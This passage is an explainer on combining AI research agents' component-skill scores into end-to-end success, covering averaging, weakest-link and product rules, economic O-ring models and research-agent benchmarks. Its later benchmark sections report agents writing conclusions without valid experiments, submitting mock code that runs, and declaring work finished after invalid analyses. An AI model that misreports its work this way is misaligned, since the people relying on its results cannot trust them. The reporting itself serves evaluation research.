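# How component-skill scores combine into end-to-end research ability

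## Component skills, end-to-end research and how each is scored

Researchers test AI systems for scientific work in two ways. Some tests separately score a single ability, called a component skill, such as finding the relevant papers, planning an experiment or writing the analysis code. Other tests give the system a research question and score its final result, which it reaches by building each step on its own earlier output. End-to-end success means completing the whole project, from the starting question to a supported result.

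Whole projects are slow to run and hard to grade, so estimating end-to-end ability from component scores is appealing, especially to anyone forecasting when AI will automate research. Doing so requires a formula for combining the scores and some knowledge of what each one measures, which varies more than a reader would guess from the numbers alone.

### A small project, stage by stage

Suppose a researcher works with a sentiment classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. The training data contains many near-copies of the same reviews. The researcher suspects that these do harm, and asks whether removing them would make the classifier more accurate on reviews from a different shop. Choosing a question that is open, worth answering and answerable with the available data is itself a skill, usually called ideation, though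 most end-to-end tests supply the question.

The next skill is literature review. The researcher searches for earlier work on duplicated training data and reads it closely enough to tell which questions it leaves open. Then comes hypothesis formation, in which the researcher turns the hunch into a claim that could turn out false: training on the cleaned data beats the alternatives by at least one percentage point of accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

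Experiment planning has to address the alternatives. The cleaned data set is also smaller than the full one, so a careful planner adds a third condition, in which the researcher deletes the same number of reviews at random. Three conditions with five runs each make fifteen runs. Coding and execution cover the program that finds near-copies, the fifteen runs, and the repair of whatever breaks. In the analysis, the researcher compares the averages, checks the differences against the spread between runs, and decides whether the claim holds. The last stage is the paper, which needs scientific writing so that a reader can see what happened and check it.

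*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same sequence to score AI systems on projects derived from published papers. It starts from a written research brief and adds a method-design stage between the claims and the experiment plan. Each stage must produce something a grader can inspect, such as a claims document with success criteria, or code with its logs and results.

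The stages of research need different measures, so component scores come in different units. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the field, lists retrieval precision, faithful citation and coverage for literature reviews. Code is increasingly tested on whether it matches the intended algorithm, not just whether it runs. The criteria for papers include writing quality and factual grounding.

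### Four kinds of score

The simplest score is a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. Testers run several trials because model outputs vary between runs. If a system tries the duplicate-review project ten times and delivers an acceptable result eight times, its pass rate is 0.8, which is an estimate of its probability of success on a single trial.

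The pass rate is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. In Anthropic's worked example, a system succeeds on 75% of single trials. If trials fail independently, its chance of passing three in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its chance of passing at least once in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, that best-of-several and single-attempt results measure different things. An average pass rate of 0.8 over many tasks could mean an 80% chance on every task, in which case retrying helps, or certain success on four tasks in five and no chance on the fifth, in which case retrying is useless.

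Another kind of score is the share of items met on a rubric, a list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, describe a typical benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of this kind, made of whole research projects on AI and language processing. Each of its forty test tasks has between 8 and 17 required yes/no items. A language model judges every item against the written report, the code and the output files together, so a statement in the report earns nothing unless the other evidence supports it. The score is the mean of the verdicts, so meeting 10 items out of 12 gives 0.833. A score of 0.80 means that the evidence supported 80% of the required items, which Li and colleagues warn is not the same as "80% quality". The items are also not independent. If a model that the task requires will not load, the items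 for its accuracy figures, its statistical comparison and its ablation (a rerun with one ingredient taken out) may all score zero.

Quality ratings place work on a graded scale. Jiang and colleagues' judge gives each item a whole number from 0 to 4, with a written description of each level. In *Dr. Claw* (2026), a study of a research workspace with an AI assistant, blind raters scored ideas, experiments and papers from 1 to 5, using a different rubric for each. Ratings put work in order, but the gap between a 3 and a 4 may not equal the gap between a 1 and a 2. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) cites this as the reason for preferring rank correlations when checking its own rubric. Averaging ratings treats the gaps as equal. Converting a rating to a fraction also requires a choice. A 4 on a 1-to-5 scale becomes 0.8 if it is divided by 5, or 0.75 if the lowest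 grade counts as zero.

The remaining kind of score is speed, measured in hours or as a ratio to the time a person would need. *Dr. Claw* logged how long each stage took but left the model's running time out of the experiment stage, so "time taken" needs a definition. An assistant that halves the time for a literature review has a speed-up of 2. Speed-up has no upper limit and doesn't measure the quality of the review. Times are hard to interpret without a quality score, which *Dr. Claw* also collected.

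A score of 0.8 might be a probability, a proportion of a checklist or a rescaled subjective rating. Confusing the first two does the most harm. For example, two systems might each attempt the example project ten times, with every run graded on a ten-item rubric. System A meets all ten items in eight runs, but crashes at the start of the other two and meets none. System B meets the same eight items in every run. Both meet an average of 0.8 of the items, but A completes the project in eight of its ten runs and B never completes it.

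More generally, suppose each run has n items and the average share met is s, so the average run misses n(1 − s) items. The proportion of runs that meet every item is lowest when the misses are spread over as many runs as possible, which gives 1 − n(1 − s), or zero if that is negative. It is highest when the misses are concentrated in runs that fail every item, which gives s. For ten items and s = 0.8, the proportion can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, so the average gives almost no information about it. At s = 0.95 the range is still 0.5 to 0.95.

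Some suites mix these units. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) combines eleven benchmarks for scientific work, including the one that Li and colleagues describe. It scores literature searches with a known answer by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned papers that are right) and recall (the share of right papers that were returned). For running code from research repositories, it requires an exact match with an expert's solution, and for long answers about the literature, it averages four measures of citation and content. It scores whole projects by the share of rubric items they meet. Nine of the eleven benchmarks test something narrower than a project, and Zhang and colleagues note that the suite's aggregate score does not come from one connected research run.

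### Strict success and partial credit

Here is a possible rubric for the duplicate-review project:

1. The literature review covers the main papers on duplicated training data.
2. The claim includes a threshold that the results could fail to reach.
3. The plan includes training on the full data.
4. The plan includes training on randomly thinned data.
5. No test review also appears in the training data.
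6. The code removes near-copies and nothing else.
7. All fifteen runs finish.
8. The analysis gives the spread between runs as well as the averages.
9. The conclusion follows from the numbers.
10. The figures in the paper match the logs.

Suppose a system meets nine of the ten required items. Partial credit averages the items, so the system scores 0.9. Strict success gives credit only if every item is met, so the system scores 0.

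Which of these scores is fairer depends on which item is missing, but each score is the same whichever item it is. If item 1 is missing, the experiment still answers the research question, and the paper needs another page and perhaps a more modest introduction. If item 5 is missing, the classifier was trained on some of the test answers. The accuracy figures are then inflated by an unknown amount, and the project has not answered the research question, however good the other nine items are.

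There is still a decent argument for partial credit. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support system that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit can also show progress when nearly every attempt falls short and strict scores are all near zero. But people mostly want research for its result, and an experiment that is nine-tenths correct may be worth nothing.

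One way out is to separate the items that can sink a project from those that only make it better or worse. You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, do this for projects that physicists drew from their own research. An automatic check compares the numerical outputs with reference values. Some rubric items are "blockers", meaning yes/no requirements essential to scientific validity. The remaining items get a score s of 0, 1 or 2 and a weight w from 1 to 10. If the automatic check and every blocker pass, the final score is

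$$S = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

with the sums running over the non-blockers only. If anything essential fails, S is 0. Applied to the example, item 5 would be a blocker. Say there are two non-blockers: literature coverage, with weight 3 and a score of 1, and clarity of writing, with weight 5 and a score of 2. A run that passes everything essential then gets 100 × (3 + 10)/16, or about 81. A run with leaked test reviews gets 0, and good writing cannot buy any of it back.

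*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), another evaluation of physics research, uses an item-by-item score and a separate verdict on "Research Closure". The verdict depends on the requirements for resolving the research question, not on whether the item score reaches a threshold. This separation seems right for the example, where no pass mark could distinguish a thin literature review from a leaked test set. Jiang and colleagues likewise judge each scientific claim as met or unmet alongside the ratings, and they don't count these verdicts in the score.

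Strict scoring can also apply to parts of a project. Zhang and colleagues describe a writing test in which a section passes only if every citation in it passes. Most of the citations could be sound even if only 20% of sections pass. They recommend that end-to-end evaluations report whole-task completion separately from average component performance, as Bragg and colleagues do.

### Model, agent and scaffold

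A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To carry out the duplicate-review project, it also needs software that lets it open files, run code, see the results and keep working for hours. This software is called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) defines a scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a language model solve such tasks. The model and scaffold together make up an agent, so any test of an agent tests both.

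Jiang and colleagues distinguish three levels of scaffold by how much of the research process they organise. A general-purpose harness runs a plain loop of reading files, editing code and executing commands. A skill-augmented harness adds reusable research skills to that loop, such as having a second model review the work. A research-orchestration system imposes its own workflow, tracks the project's state and coordinates several agents. The people who wrote that workflow have already done some of the planning, so the agent's score includes their contribution.

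Kapoor and colleagues treat model, scaffold and benchmark as three separate dimensions, because changing the scaffold can greatly alter both accuracy and cost. A literature score from one scaffold and a coding score from another belong to two different agents, even if both use the same model. Combining the scores can therefore be misleading, because there may be no single agent with both abilities at the measured level.

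### A stage on its own and a stage inside a full run

A component score also depends on what the agent starts from. Jiang and colleagues run their stages in two modes. In a stagewise run, the agent begins each stage in a fresh workspace, with inputs derived by the evaluators from the published paper for all the preceding stages. In an end-to-end run, it works from its own earlier output, including any errors.

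In the analysis stage of the example, an agent given correct inputs receives a sound table of results from fifteen runs and only has to read it properly. In a full run it receives its own table, and if test reviews leaked into the training data two stages earlier, even a flawless analysis ends in an unsupported conclusion. A stagewise pass rate is thus a conditional probability, the chance of getting a stage right given that everything before it was right. The full run has the advantage of letting the agent go back. An agent that finds the accuracy suspiciously high may recheck the data and rerun the experiment, which it can't do in a stagewise run of the analysis.

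Even tests labelled "end-to-end" start at different points. In the test by You and colleagues, the agent gets a high-level prompt, like a supervisor's instructions at the start of a project, with no method specified. Li and colleagues describe tasks that specify the hypothesis, variables, comparison groups and measurements, so much of the planning is done before the agent starts. Zhang and colleagues note that other systems start from code templates. The same agent could do well from one starting point and badly from another.

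### The prediction problem

Suppose one agent, using one scaffold, passes each of the six stages after the question with probability 0.8, in single attempts and with correct inputs. For the whole project, an average or a weakest-link rule gives a success probability of 0.8, while a product gives about 0.26. The six scores alone are not enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth. We would need to know whether failures tend to occur in the same runs, whether the agent can implement its plan faithfully in code, and how often it catches a leaked test set before it writes the paper. The result also depends on how many attempts the agent gets, who picks the best one, and how much of the workflow a person designed.

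## Averages, weakest links and products as rules for combining skills

When every component score is 0.8, the average and the weakest link are both 0.8, so it takes an uneven agent to make all three rules disagree. Suppose an agent works on projects like the duplicate-review study and scores 0.95 on literature review, 0.90 on coding, 0.90 on writing, 0.85 on analysis and 0.40 on experiment planning. Write $x_i$ for the score on component $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The additive rule A, the weakest-link rule M and the multiplicative rule P are

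$$A = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad M = \min_i x_i, \qquad P = \prod_i x_i$$

With equal weights, the average A is 4.00/5, or 0.80. The minimum M is the planning score, 0.40. The product P is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.40, or about 0.26. For scores between 0 and 1, the product is always at most the minimum, which is at most the average.

### What a small gain is worth

Under the additive rule, a small gain in a component raises the total by the gain times the component's weight, whatever the other scores are. Five extra points in either literature review or planning add one point to the total. A developer should therefore work on the component that takes the least effort to improve. That may well be planning, because its score of 0.40 leaves more room for improvement than literature review's 0.95. Halving the shortfall in planning adds 0.06 to the average, while halving it in literature review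 adds only 0.005.

Under the weakest-link rule, only a gain in planning raises the end-to-end score, and it does so by the same amount. Once planning reaches 0.85, planning and analysis have to improve together to raise the score further.

Under the multiplicative rule, each point gained in a component raises the product $P$ by $P/x_i$ points, where $P/x_i$ is the product of all the other scores. This is 0.65 for planning and 0.28 for literature review, so planning is again the best target, though improving the other skills also raises the product. A 1% improvement in any component raises the product by 1%, but a five-point gain is a 12.5% improvement on planning's 0.40 and only about a 5% improvement on literature review's 0.95.

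| Change to the agent | Average | Weakest link | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Literature review from 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Planning from 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Planning from 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Everything except planning to 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Perfecting the four strong skills raises the average to 0.88, but the minimum and the product reach only 0.40. A developer who tracked only the average could see it rise for a long time while the agent still couldn't plan an experiment.

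### One family of rules

The average and the minimum look like unrelated formulas, but both belong to a family that economists call the constant-elasticity function and statisticians call the power mean:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i w_i x_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

At r = 1, Y is the weighted average. As r approaches 0, Y approaches the geometric mean, which for five equally weighted scores is the fifth root of their product. At r = −1, Y is the harmonic mean. As r falls further, the smallest score's term dominates the sum, and Y approaches that score.

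The exponent r determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Suppose planning slips from 0.40 to 0.38, and the developer wants to restore the overall score by improving the literature review alone. Under the average, the literature score has to rise by 0.02, from 0.95 to 0.97. Under the geometric mean, it has to rise to 1.00, because 0.95 × 0.40 equals 1.00 × 0.38. Under the harmonic mean, it would have to reach 1.09, which is impossible. Under the minimum, no literature score can restore the overall score, because planning is still the lower of the two.

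A small gain in component i raises $Y$ by $w_i (Y/x_i)^{1-r}$ per point. With equal weights, a small gain in planning therefore raises $Y$ by $(0.95/0.40)^{1-r}$ times as much as the same gain in literature review.

| r | Elasticity σ | Name | Score of the example agent | Value of a planning point, in literature points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | geometric mean | 0.76 | 2.4 |
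| −1 | 0.5 | harmonic mean | 0.72 | 5.6 |
| −4 | 0.2 | (none) | 0.58 | 76 |
| −∞ | 0 | minimum | 0.40 | unlimited |

The geometric mean of 0.76 is the score that each of five equal components would need to give a product of 0.26. The geometric mean ranks five-skill agents in the same order as the product does, but it isn't a probability of success. The plain product doesn't belong to this family of means, because halving all five scores halves every mean in the table but divides the product by 32.

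Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the family to ten published ability scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). GPT-5 gets 58% by the arithmetic mean, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean, largely because it scores zero on storing long-term memories. A single zero would normally make the geometric mean zero too, but Fourati replaces zero scores with one in a million, which produces the 16%. Replacing them with 1% instead would give a geometric mean of nearly 40%. So when a component is close to zero, the handling of very low scores can matter about as much as the choice of r.

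Fourati proposes averaging Y over all values of r from −1 to 1, because the arithmetic mean can hide a severe weakness, while the minimum changes only when the worst ability improves. This average gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. It is a reasonable way to summarise a profile without choosing r, but it doesn't help much with forecasting, because forecasters want to know the value of r.

### Products of qualities and products of probabilities

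People multiply component scores for two different reasons. In reliability engineering, the scores are probabilities that each part works. If the project needs every part and the parts fail independently, multiplication follows from probability theory. Without assuming independence, the five pass rates in the example are compatible with any success rate from 0 to 0.40. In economics, the scores are often qualities, and multiplying them is a hypothesis that a 10% flaw in the code takes 10% off whatever the project would otherwise have been worth.

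Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, defines a worker's skill q at a task as the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone who takes 5% off the value every time. If mistakes are independent, expected output is the same in both cases.

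As with averages of rubric items, the same product can correspond to very different rates of strict success. If the example agent's scores are probabilities, about 26 in 100 projects succeed, but if they measure quality, every project has 26% of its full value and none succeeds. The product of a pass rate for coding and a rubric score for writing is even harder to interpret, unless the writing score measures the share of value that remains.

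### Kremer's O-ring theory

The theory takes its name from the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Kremer's formula for expected output is

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB$$

Here y is output, k is capital, and α sets how strongly output responds to capital. There are n tasks with one worker each, and B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, when every task is done perfectly. In the model, firms can't replace quality with quantity. For example, they can't hire two mediocre chefs in place of one good chef and get the same result.

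The best-known result of the product rule is that good workers end up working with other good workers. Suppose two firms each need two tasks done, and a firm's output is the product of its two workers' skills. Two of the four available workers have a skill of 0.9 and two have a skill of 0.5. If each firm hires two workers of equal skill, total output is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. If each firm hires one good and one poor worker, total output is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. For any two skill levels a and b, pairing workers of equal skill produces (a − b)² more than mixing them. In a market, the firm that already has a good worker gains most from hiring another, so it bids the most.

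Under an additive rule, the allocation of the four workers would make no difference. Under a weakest-link rule, sorting also produces more total output, 1.4 compared with 1.0. Kremer points out that the result holds for any symmetric production function in which more skill in one task raises the value of skill in another. Sorting is therefore evidence against a simple sum, but not for a product in particular. Kremer cites, among other facts, that secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks, but he accepts that each such fact could have other causes.

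Someone who builds research agents out of several models faces the same choice. If they have two planners and two coders of different quality, the multiplicative rule favours pairing the best planner with the best coder over using a strong coder to compensate for a weak planner.

Under the theory, small differences in skill also matter a great deal when there are many tasks. With ten tasks, a skill of 0.99 in every task gives 0.90 of full value, and a skill of 0.95 gives 0.60. In one of Kremer's examples, skill in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting, falls by half across an economy. Output falls by 75%, and so does the benefit of becoming more skilled at any of the other tasks. Similarly, raising the example agent's planning score from 0.40 to 0.80 would double the value of every later improvement in coding or analysis, whereas under an additive rule it would leave that value unchanged.

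Two of Kremer's qualifications to the product rule also apply to research. First, the rule doesn't fit backups. If two pilots share a cockpit and either can land the plane, the best arrangement is to pair the strongest pilots with the weakest. A second agent that checks the first agent's plans is also a backup, so its score shouldn't be multiplied in as another necessary step. Second, the same work can be divided into different numbers of tasks. Kremer notes that waiting on tables could be one task with a skill of 0.97, or three (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the payment) with a skill of about 0.99 each. The product is the same as long as the smaller tasks are measured properly. A forecaster who splits coding into three parts and gives each part the old score of 0.90 lowers the prediction without learning anything about the agent.

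### Jones's weak links

In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, Jones (2011) uses the constant-elasticity function to study why some countries are so much richer than others. Jones sets the elasticity of substitution between inputs below one, so that the worst inputs have the most influence on output. For example, instructions for making socks are of little use to a firm that can't get knitting machines, thread or steady electricity.

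A weak link does less damage if resources can move towards it. Suppose each skill contributes its score multiplied by the effort spent on it, and the project is only as good as the smallest contribution. If the example agent divides its effort equally, the result is 0.40. If it moves effort around until all five contributions are equal, planning gets 36% of the total instead of 20%, literature review gets 15%, and the result rises to 0.72, the harmonic mean of the scores. Jones derives the same result for an economy without distortions, where a competitive market allocates capital and labour so that output equals the harmonic mean instead of the minimum that fixed shares would give. Partly because of this kind of substitution, weak links in Jones's model often had smaller effects than one might have expected.

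Kremer's model doesn't allow this kind of rescue. Which model fits an AI agent depends on why its score is low. If the agent writes better plans when it gets more computing time, a planning score measured on a fixed budget exaggerates the problem. But if it doesn't realise that the smaller, cleaned data set needs a control with randomly deleted reviews, more effort may just produce more plans without the control.

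*Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, 2019) found that a team's citation impact was typically close to the harmonic mean of its members' individual impact, so the less-cited members counted for more. The data covered 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. Teams also tended to form among people with similar impact, which fits Kremer's prediction. This is only loose evidence about AI agents, since team members aren't component skills and citations don't measure whether a result is correct.

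Economists have since applied both models to automation. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) multiplies task qualities, and *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses weak links.

### Which rule fits which part of a project

Some research components are like the blockers in You and colleagues' physics benchmark, and others are like its ordinary items. If the plan for the duplicate-review study leaves out the randomly thinned data, nobody can tell whether a change in accuracy came from removing near-copies or from training on less data. Good code and clear writing can't fix that. A dull introduction loses the paper some readers but doesn't invalidate its finding.

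This suggests multiplying the scores for essential components and averaging the rest, as that benchmark does. As a rough illustration, we can treat the example agent's scores for planning, coding and analysis as probabilities of getting the essentials right, and its scores for literature review and writing as measures of quality. If failures are independent, the agent gets all the essentials right in 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 31% of projects. Multiplying this by 0.925, the average of the other two scores, gives an expected score of about 0.28. That is close to the plain product of all five scores, 0.26, but only because the agent's weakness is in planning, an essential component. If the planning and writing scores were swapped, the plain product would still be 0.26, but the mixed rule would give 0.46.

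The weakest-link rule fits best where one component sets a ceiling. An agent that produces four sound plans a week but could run nine experiments will finish four projects a week, and faster coding won't change that. Measurement can also set the ceiling. If the test set is too small to detect a one-point difference in accuracy, a better analysis of the same results won't help much. Here a second, milder weakness does no extra harm, but a product rule would still lower the overall score for it.

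The additive rule is more plausible than the O-ring story suggests. A failed project can still produce a useful literature review, a cleaned data set, or working code that others can use. One skill can also substitute for another. An agent that codes quickly can run every plausible control instead of picking the right one in advance. An agent that reads well can copy a sound design from an earlier paper. An agent that analyses carefully may notice that the accuracy is suspiciously high and check for leaked reviews.

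Averaging also has a statistical advantage. Measurement errors partly cancel in an average, but they bias a minimum downwards, because the lowest of several noisy scores is often one that measurement error has lowered. If five skills all have a true score of 0.80 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the expected minimum is about 0.74. This bias matters a lot for an agent with similar scores across skills, but hardly matters for the example agent, whose planning score is far below the rest.

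Some of the best data on how experts weigh components come from grant review. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) covers 123,707 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers scored each application on significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment, and the 71,651 that reached a panel discussion also got an overall score. In a linear regression on the five scores, approach was the main predictor of the overall score, followed by significance. If a weighted sum describes how experts judge research, the weights are very unequal, and the equal weights in the example are a poor default. But the study can't show that a sum is the right form, because a linear regression mostly assumes one. It also covers reviewers' opinions of proposals, not the success of finished projects.

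An additive score also requires two judgements that are easy to make by accident. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls them commensurability and compensability. Commensurability is whether a gain of 0.05 means the same amount of improvement on each component. Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't guarantee this. Compensability is whether strength in one component may offset failure in another for a given purpose. In Reynolds's example of a legal research assistant, correct statements elsewhere in the memo don't make up for a citation to a source that can't be found.

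### What data would tell the rules apart

If the component scores and the whole-project score are all pass rates, the whole-project score alone can help show which rule fits. Twenty projects would usually be enough to tell a success rate of 0.80 from one of 0.26. Telling 0.40 from 0.26 takes around eighty independent projects for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

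Score levels are less useful when the whole is graded on a different scale from the parts. It is then better to change two components separately and see whether their effects interact. Suppose a developer raises the example agent's analysis score from 0.85 to 0.95, first with planning at 0.40 and then with planning at 0.90.

| Rule | Gain with planning at 0.40 | Gain with planning at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
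| Additive | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Weakest-link | 0 | 0.05 |
| Multiplicative | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The additive rule predicts equal gains, the multiplicative rule predicts gains in proportion to the planning score, and the weakest-link rule predicts no gain until planning improves. With scores from enough agents, a researcher could also estimate r directly by fitting the constant-elasticity function to them.

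Existing models are not ideal for such a test because their abilities tend to rise and fall together. Reynolds cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac (2024) of 591 models on 12 tests, which found a strong general factor. If one agent beats another on every component, all three rules normally give it the higher score. The informative comparisons are between agents with uneven scores and agents with even ones. An agent that scores 0.60 on everything has a lower average than the example agent (0.60 against 0.80) and a lower product (0.08 against 0.26), but a higher minimum (0.60 against 0.40). Researchers may have to build uneven agents deliberately, for instance by using a weaker model for one stage.

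For learning whether component profiles predict outcomes, the number of agents matters more than the number of runs. Reynolds points out that a single system has just one profile of scores, so attaching that profile to hundreds of test cases only repeats the same scores. Many different systems are needed, all tested on the same cases.

The whole-project score must also be measured separately from the components. If it is the share of rubric items met, and those items divide into planning, coding, analysis and so on, an additive rule will fit well because the graders added up the items. Scoring strict success, or judging whether the project answered its question, avoids this problem. Similar percentages on unrelated tests can't replace such a measure. Fourati compares GPT-5's averaged ability score of 24% with its scores of about 10% and 18%, in two configurations, on the reasoning benchmark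 ARC-AGI-2, and treats the rough agreement as support for the measure. But an averaged ability score and a share of puzzles solved are in different units, and the comparison covers only two models.

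## Agents that do well on the parts and fail on the whole

Several benchmarks grade each piece of research both item by item and as a whole, and agents usually do much better item by item. An early example is *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which has 461 tasks from 51 published AI papers. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. A language model scores the design, the code and the conclusion against the original study, and an automatic check reruns the code in a clean environment.

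In May 2025, the best agent was OpenAI's o3-mini in OpenHands, a coding scaffold. It scored 18.4% on design, 20.3% on implementation, 15.0% on execution and 21.0% on conclusions, but got everything right on only about two of the 420 tasks that reached the execution check (0.5%). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on implementation (35.0%) and execution (33.2%), but got everything right on only one of 235 tasks (0.4%).

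Kon and colleagues also added the requirements in stages. The average score across agents was 20.6% when a run only had to pass a check for violations such as fake data. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be right, to 0.4% when the code also had to be right, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run. Some component scores were misleading because agents could write a plausible conclusion without a valid experiment, and mock code could run without errors.

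These agents didn't do well on the parts either, and they had at most 40 minutes per task, so a completion rate near zero is unsurprising. Newer models have much better component scores. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten agents could reproduce results from 93 papers in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. Each agent had the paper and the specialised simulation software. The evaluators reran each submitted package from scratch and counted only the results from the rerun.

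In October 2026, the best agent was OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, running in the company's Codex coding scaffold. It scored 72.7% on modelling, 69.4% on execution and 52.8% on validation, which measures whether the processed results support the paper's claim. Its overall rubric score was 59.1%, but it fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results, where a full reproduction requires a score above 90%.

Attempts that scored well on both modelling and execution were more likely to be full reproductions, but most still fell short. Of the 930 attempts by all ten agents, 304 scored at least 80% on both, and 53 of those (17%) were full reproductions, compared with about 4% of the other 626. In one attempt, GPT-6-Astra got full marks for running its simulation of an optical coupler but 41.9% for validation.

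### Tracing a claim back to the data

A conclusion can look correct despite a mistake made several steps earlier. *SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a study of food-delivery work in extreme heat. The source data store an estimate and its confidence limits on a logarithmic scale. An agent that converts only the estimate can report the correct 18% increase in workload but plot the uncertainty band on the wrong scale.

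The benchmark has 100 cases from 27 published articles, mostly in the social, computing and cognitive sciences. The agent gets a question, data that are ready for analysis, and some context. It submits code, numerical results, a figure and a set of short claims. The tasks cover analysis and reporting, but not literature review or planning the original study.

The evaluators score each claim by tracing its support paths, the chains of steps that lead from the data through the code and results to the claim. Every item on a path gets a score from 0 to 1. A path is only as good as its worst item, and if the run contains several acceptable paths to the claim, the best one counts:

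$$S_k(c) = \max_{p}\;\min_{z \in p} s(z)$$

Here c is the claim, p is an accepted path, and s(z) is the score of item z on that path. The label k stands for either computational or visual support, because a main claim needs both. The claim's final score is the lowest of its computational support, its visual support, and a separate score for the claim itself.

Suppose an agent claims that removing near-copies improves the review classifier by 1.4 percentage points. It reaches this number in two ways, and each path gets the lowest of its scores for data, processing and result. Comparing averages scores 1.0, 0.5 and 0.9, so that path gets 0.5. Fitting a regression to all fifteen runs scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9, so that path gets 0.8. The computational support is the higher of the two, 0.8. If the visual support is 0.9 and the claim itself gets 1.0, the final score is the lowest of the three, which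 is again 0.8. The regression makes up for the weaker comparison of averages, but even a perfect chart wouldn't raise the score of either analysis.

This is a weakest-link rule with backups. Liu and colleagues chose it as a standard of evidence, so low scores under it don't show that research ability itself follows a weakest-link rule.

They report a soft chain score, which gives partial credit for supported claims, and a strict success rate. For strict success, the code must run, every required claim must be fully supported, no main claim can be unsupported, and the figure must meet all its essential requirements. They tested 11 configurations, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The table gives four of the results from September 2026, in percent.

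| Configuration | Code runs | Accuracy of results | Claims match own results | Soft chain score | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | 100.0 | 68.2 | 93.4 | 62.6 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, high reasoning | 100.0 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 61.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6, low reasoning | 88.0 | 47.2 | 97.9 | 43.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 79.0 | 36.4 | 73.2 | 35.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.5 has the best soft and strict scores. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 produces code that runs in 79% of cases, but only 1% of its cases have complete support from start to finish.

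The agents' claims matched their results 91.8% of the time when the results were right and 91.0% of the time when they were wrong. An agent's ability to describe its results accurately therefore gives almost no information about whether those results are correct. These agents would deserve a high score on a test of that skill alone, but the score would be a poor guide to whether anyone should believe their conclusions.

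*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) criticises final scores for ranking systems without showing where a run went wrong. Liu and colleagues look for the first step that failed in each run. Of 936 runs without strict success, 48.2% first failed in selecting or transforming the data, 30.1% because the code didn't run or the submission was incomplete, and 11.9% in computing the results. Only 9.8% first failed in the figure, the claims or the record of sources. The evaluators saw only the submitted files, so they can't tell whether an early error came from a bad plan or from bad code.

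### Reports of completion

The agents' own checks miss many of these errors. According to *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows, agents often check whether the code runs and the files exist, but not whether the result fits the evidence. They may then continue with an invalid analysis and report that they have finished.

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do well on the parts of a task but fail on the whole. It tested twelve models on 97 complete scientific workflows, from quantum chemistry to electrochemistry. Each workflow gives the agent a research question, fixed input data and a list of required outputs, such as code, tables, figures and a report. In one task, the agent uses 18 microscope images to measure how fast cells close a wound, compares two groups statistically and documents the method.

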